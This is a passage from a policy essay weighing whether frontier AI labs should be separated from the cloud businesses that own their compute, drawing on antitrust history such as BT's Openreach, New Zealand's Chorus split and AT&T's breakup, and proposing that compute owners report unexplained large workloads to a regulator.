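In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that a ban on owning both a platform and a business that competes on it can be easier to enforce than a rule against favoritism, because a regulator can see who owns a company more easily than it can detect thousands of small acts of discrimination. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, applies antimonopoly thinking to the layers of the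 AI industry, from chips to applications.

Forethought makes a similar recommendation, which it calls "vertical disintegration", but its reason is that decisions about powerful AI would then require more than one company. The two aims can lead to different rules. A competition authority might be satisfied once outside customers had fair access to Google's cloud, even if Google kept separate data centers for its own lab.

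In that case, separation would do little to prevent misuse, because even half of Google's compute would be more than enough for a secret project. Ramzanali's proposal also leaves out Meta, which has no cloud business to sell. To restore the check that an outside compute owner provides at both companies, a law would have to bar frontier labs from owning the data centers they use.

### Would the founders own both halves?

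A spin-off normally gives the parent's shareholders shares in the new company. If Alphabet spun off Google's cloud business with the same share classes as its own, Page and Brin would start out with a majority of the votes in both companies, and the separate boards and chief executives would still answer to them.

American railroads found a similar gap in a 1906 law that barred them from carrying most goods they produced or owned. The law was meant to separate them from coal mining, but in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. Later rulings narrowed this exception, though some railroads were able to keep control of their mines for years.

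Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring a sale to unrelated investors or by making the founders give up their extra votes in one of the companies. The second option may be more realistic because buyers might struggle to pay for a business as large as Google Cloud.

### Objections to separation

Google designs its chips, data centers and models together, and separating the lab from the compute business would make that harder. The lab might have to reveal future plans to a supplier that also served its competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI have built leading models mostly on rented machines, so common ownership isn't necessary. Anthropic still plans to lease more chips directly, which suggests that greater control is useful to a developer.

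The second objection is that a separated lab would have to raise money elsewhere. Amazon's cloud business earns 66 percent of the company's profits, according to Ramzanali, and those profits can pay for AI research and new data centers. Ramzanali replies that separation could raise the value of the businesses, because some investors would like to own shares in a cloud company alone. That would help shareholders, but the lab might still be unable to afford its next model.

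Opponents also worry about China, where Alibaba would keep its cloud and lab together while American companies spent years separating theirs. Ramzanali counters that a few dominant cloud companies will hold back the American inventions needed to compete. Neither prediction has strong evidence behind it. A slow, disputed breakup during a compute shortage could plausibly delay some American projects, including dangerous ones.

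### What authorities in the US, UK and EU have done

Authorities have focused more on cloud companies' business terms than on breaking them up. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission staff report warned in January 2025 that the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic could make switching suppliers harder and give the cloud companies sensitive information, but it did not recommend separation.

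The US Justice Department went further in its case against Google's search monopoly when it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025. In September, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google's search engine.

In July 2025, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, but not for Google, whose UK share was much smaller. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest technology platforms. The act allows the Commission to order a breakup, but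 only after a company has repeatedly broken those rules.

None of these steps would have separated a cloud business from an AI lab. The British and European inquiries also focused on two companies whose own labs are less prominent than Google DeepMind or Meta's lab. A developer that keeps its compute for itself has few cloud customers who could complain, so competition authorities have little reason to start with it.

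### What happened when phone companies split

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, separated its local network from the rest of its business in two stages. In 2005 it agreed to put the network into a division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's competitors and BT's own retail business equally. About a decade later the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favor BT, especially in investment decisions. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a distinct company with its own board, though BT still owns it.

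New Zealand required separate ownership, so Telecom New Zealand split in 2011 to let its network business take part in a government-backed fiber program. Chorus took over the network and could sell only wholesale services, while the remaining company, now called Spark, served the public.

Both countries then built a lot of fiber. By 2025 it reached more than three-quarters of British homes, up from about 3 percent in 2017, and New Zealand's program reached 87 percent of the population by the end of 2022. This is some evidence against the claim that separated owners stop investing. But public money helped in New Zealand and new competitors built many of the British lines, so separation may have contributed little. AI data centers also need new chips every few years, whereas fiber can last for decades.

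Separation can weaken over time, as it did in the American telephone industry. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government lawsuit. A 1996 law allowed those companies to enter the long-distance business once they opened their networks to competitors. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

### Would a separated owner police the lab or sell to it?

A separated compute owner would probably behave much like Chorus, selling capacity to everyone without monitoring how customers use it. Chorus has no duty to ask what Spark's customers do on its lines, and telephone companies generally may not listen to calls without legal authority. They can help the police by carrying out a court order, after someone else has found reason to suspect a crime.

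The money would encourage the same behavior. SpaceX first charged Anthropic about $4,200 a month for each H100-equivalent at Colossus 1. At that price, the 1.58 million H100-equivalents that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 would cost about $79 billion a year. A customer that large would negotiate a discount, but it would still use about a third of the machines that Google owned at the time. A new company with lenders to repay would be very reluctant to accuse that customer of anything.

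Competition rules might bar a compute owner from cutting off a lab on suspicion alone. Ramzanali also proposes neutrality rules, which would require a cloud company to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. These rules would protect Anthropic from a rival that used a pretext to cut off its compute. They would also give a lab's leader grounds to sue if the owner cut off the lab over a suspicion it could not prove.

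Separation would therefore need a second law setting out when the compute owner must act. The law could require the owner to measure every large workload, compare the results with the lab's description of it, and report serious differences to a regulator. The regulator or a court could then order a suspension, and the owner would not be liable for obeying. The owner would not have to judge whether a project was harmful, because it is poorly placed to do so. It also could not ignore a serious difference to please its customer.

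For the first few years, former Google employees would run Google's former data centers. They would know the lab's habits well enough to recognize an odd workload but might find it awkward to report their old colleagues.
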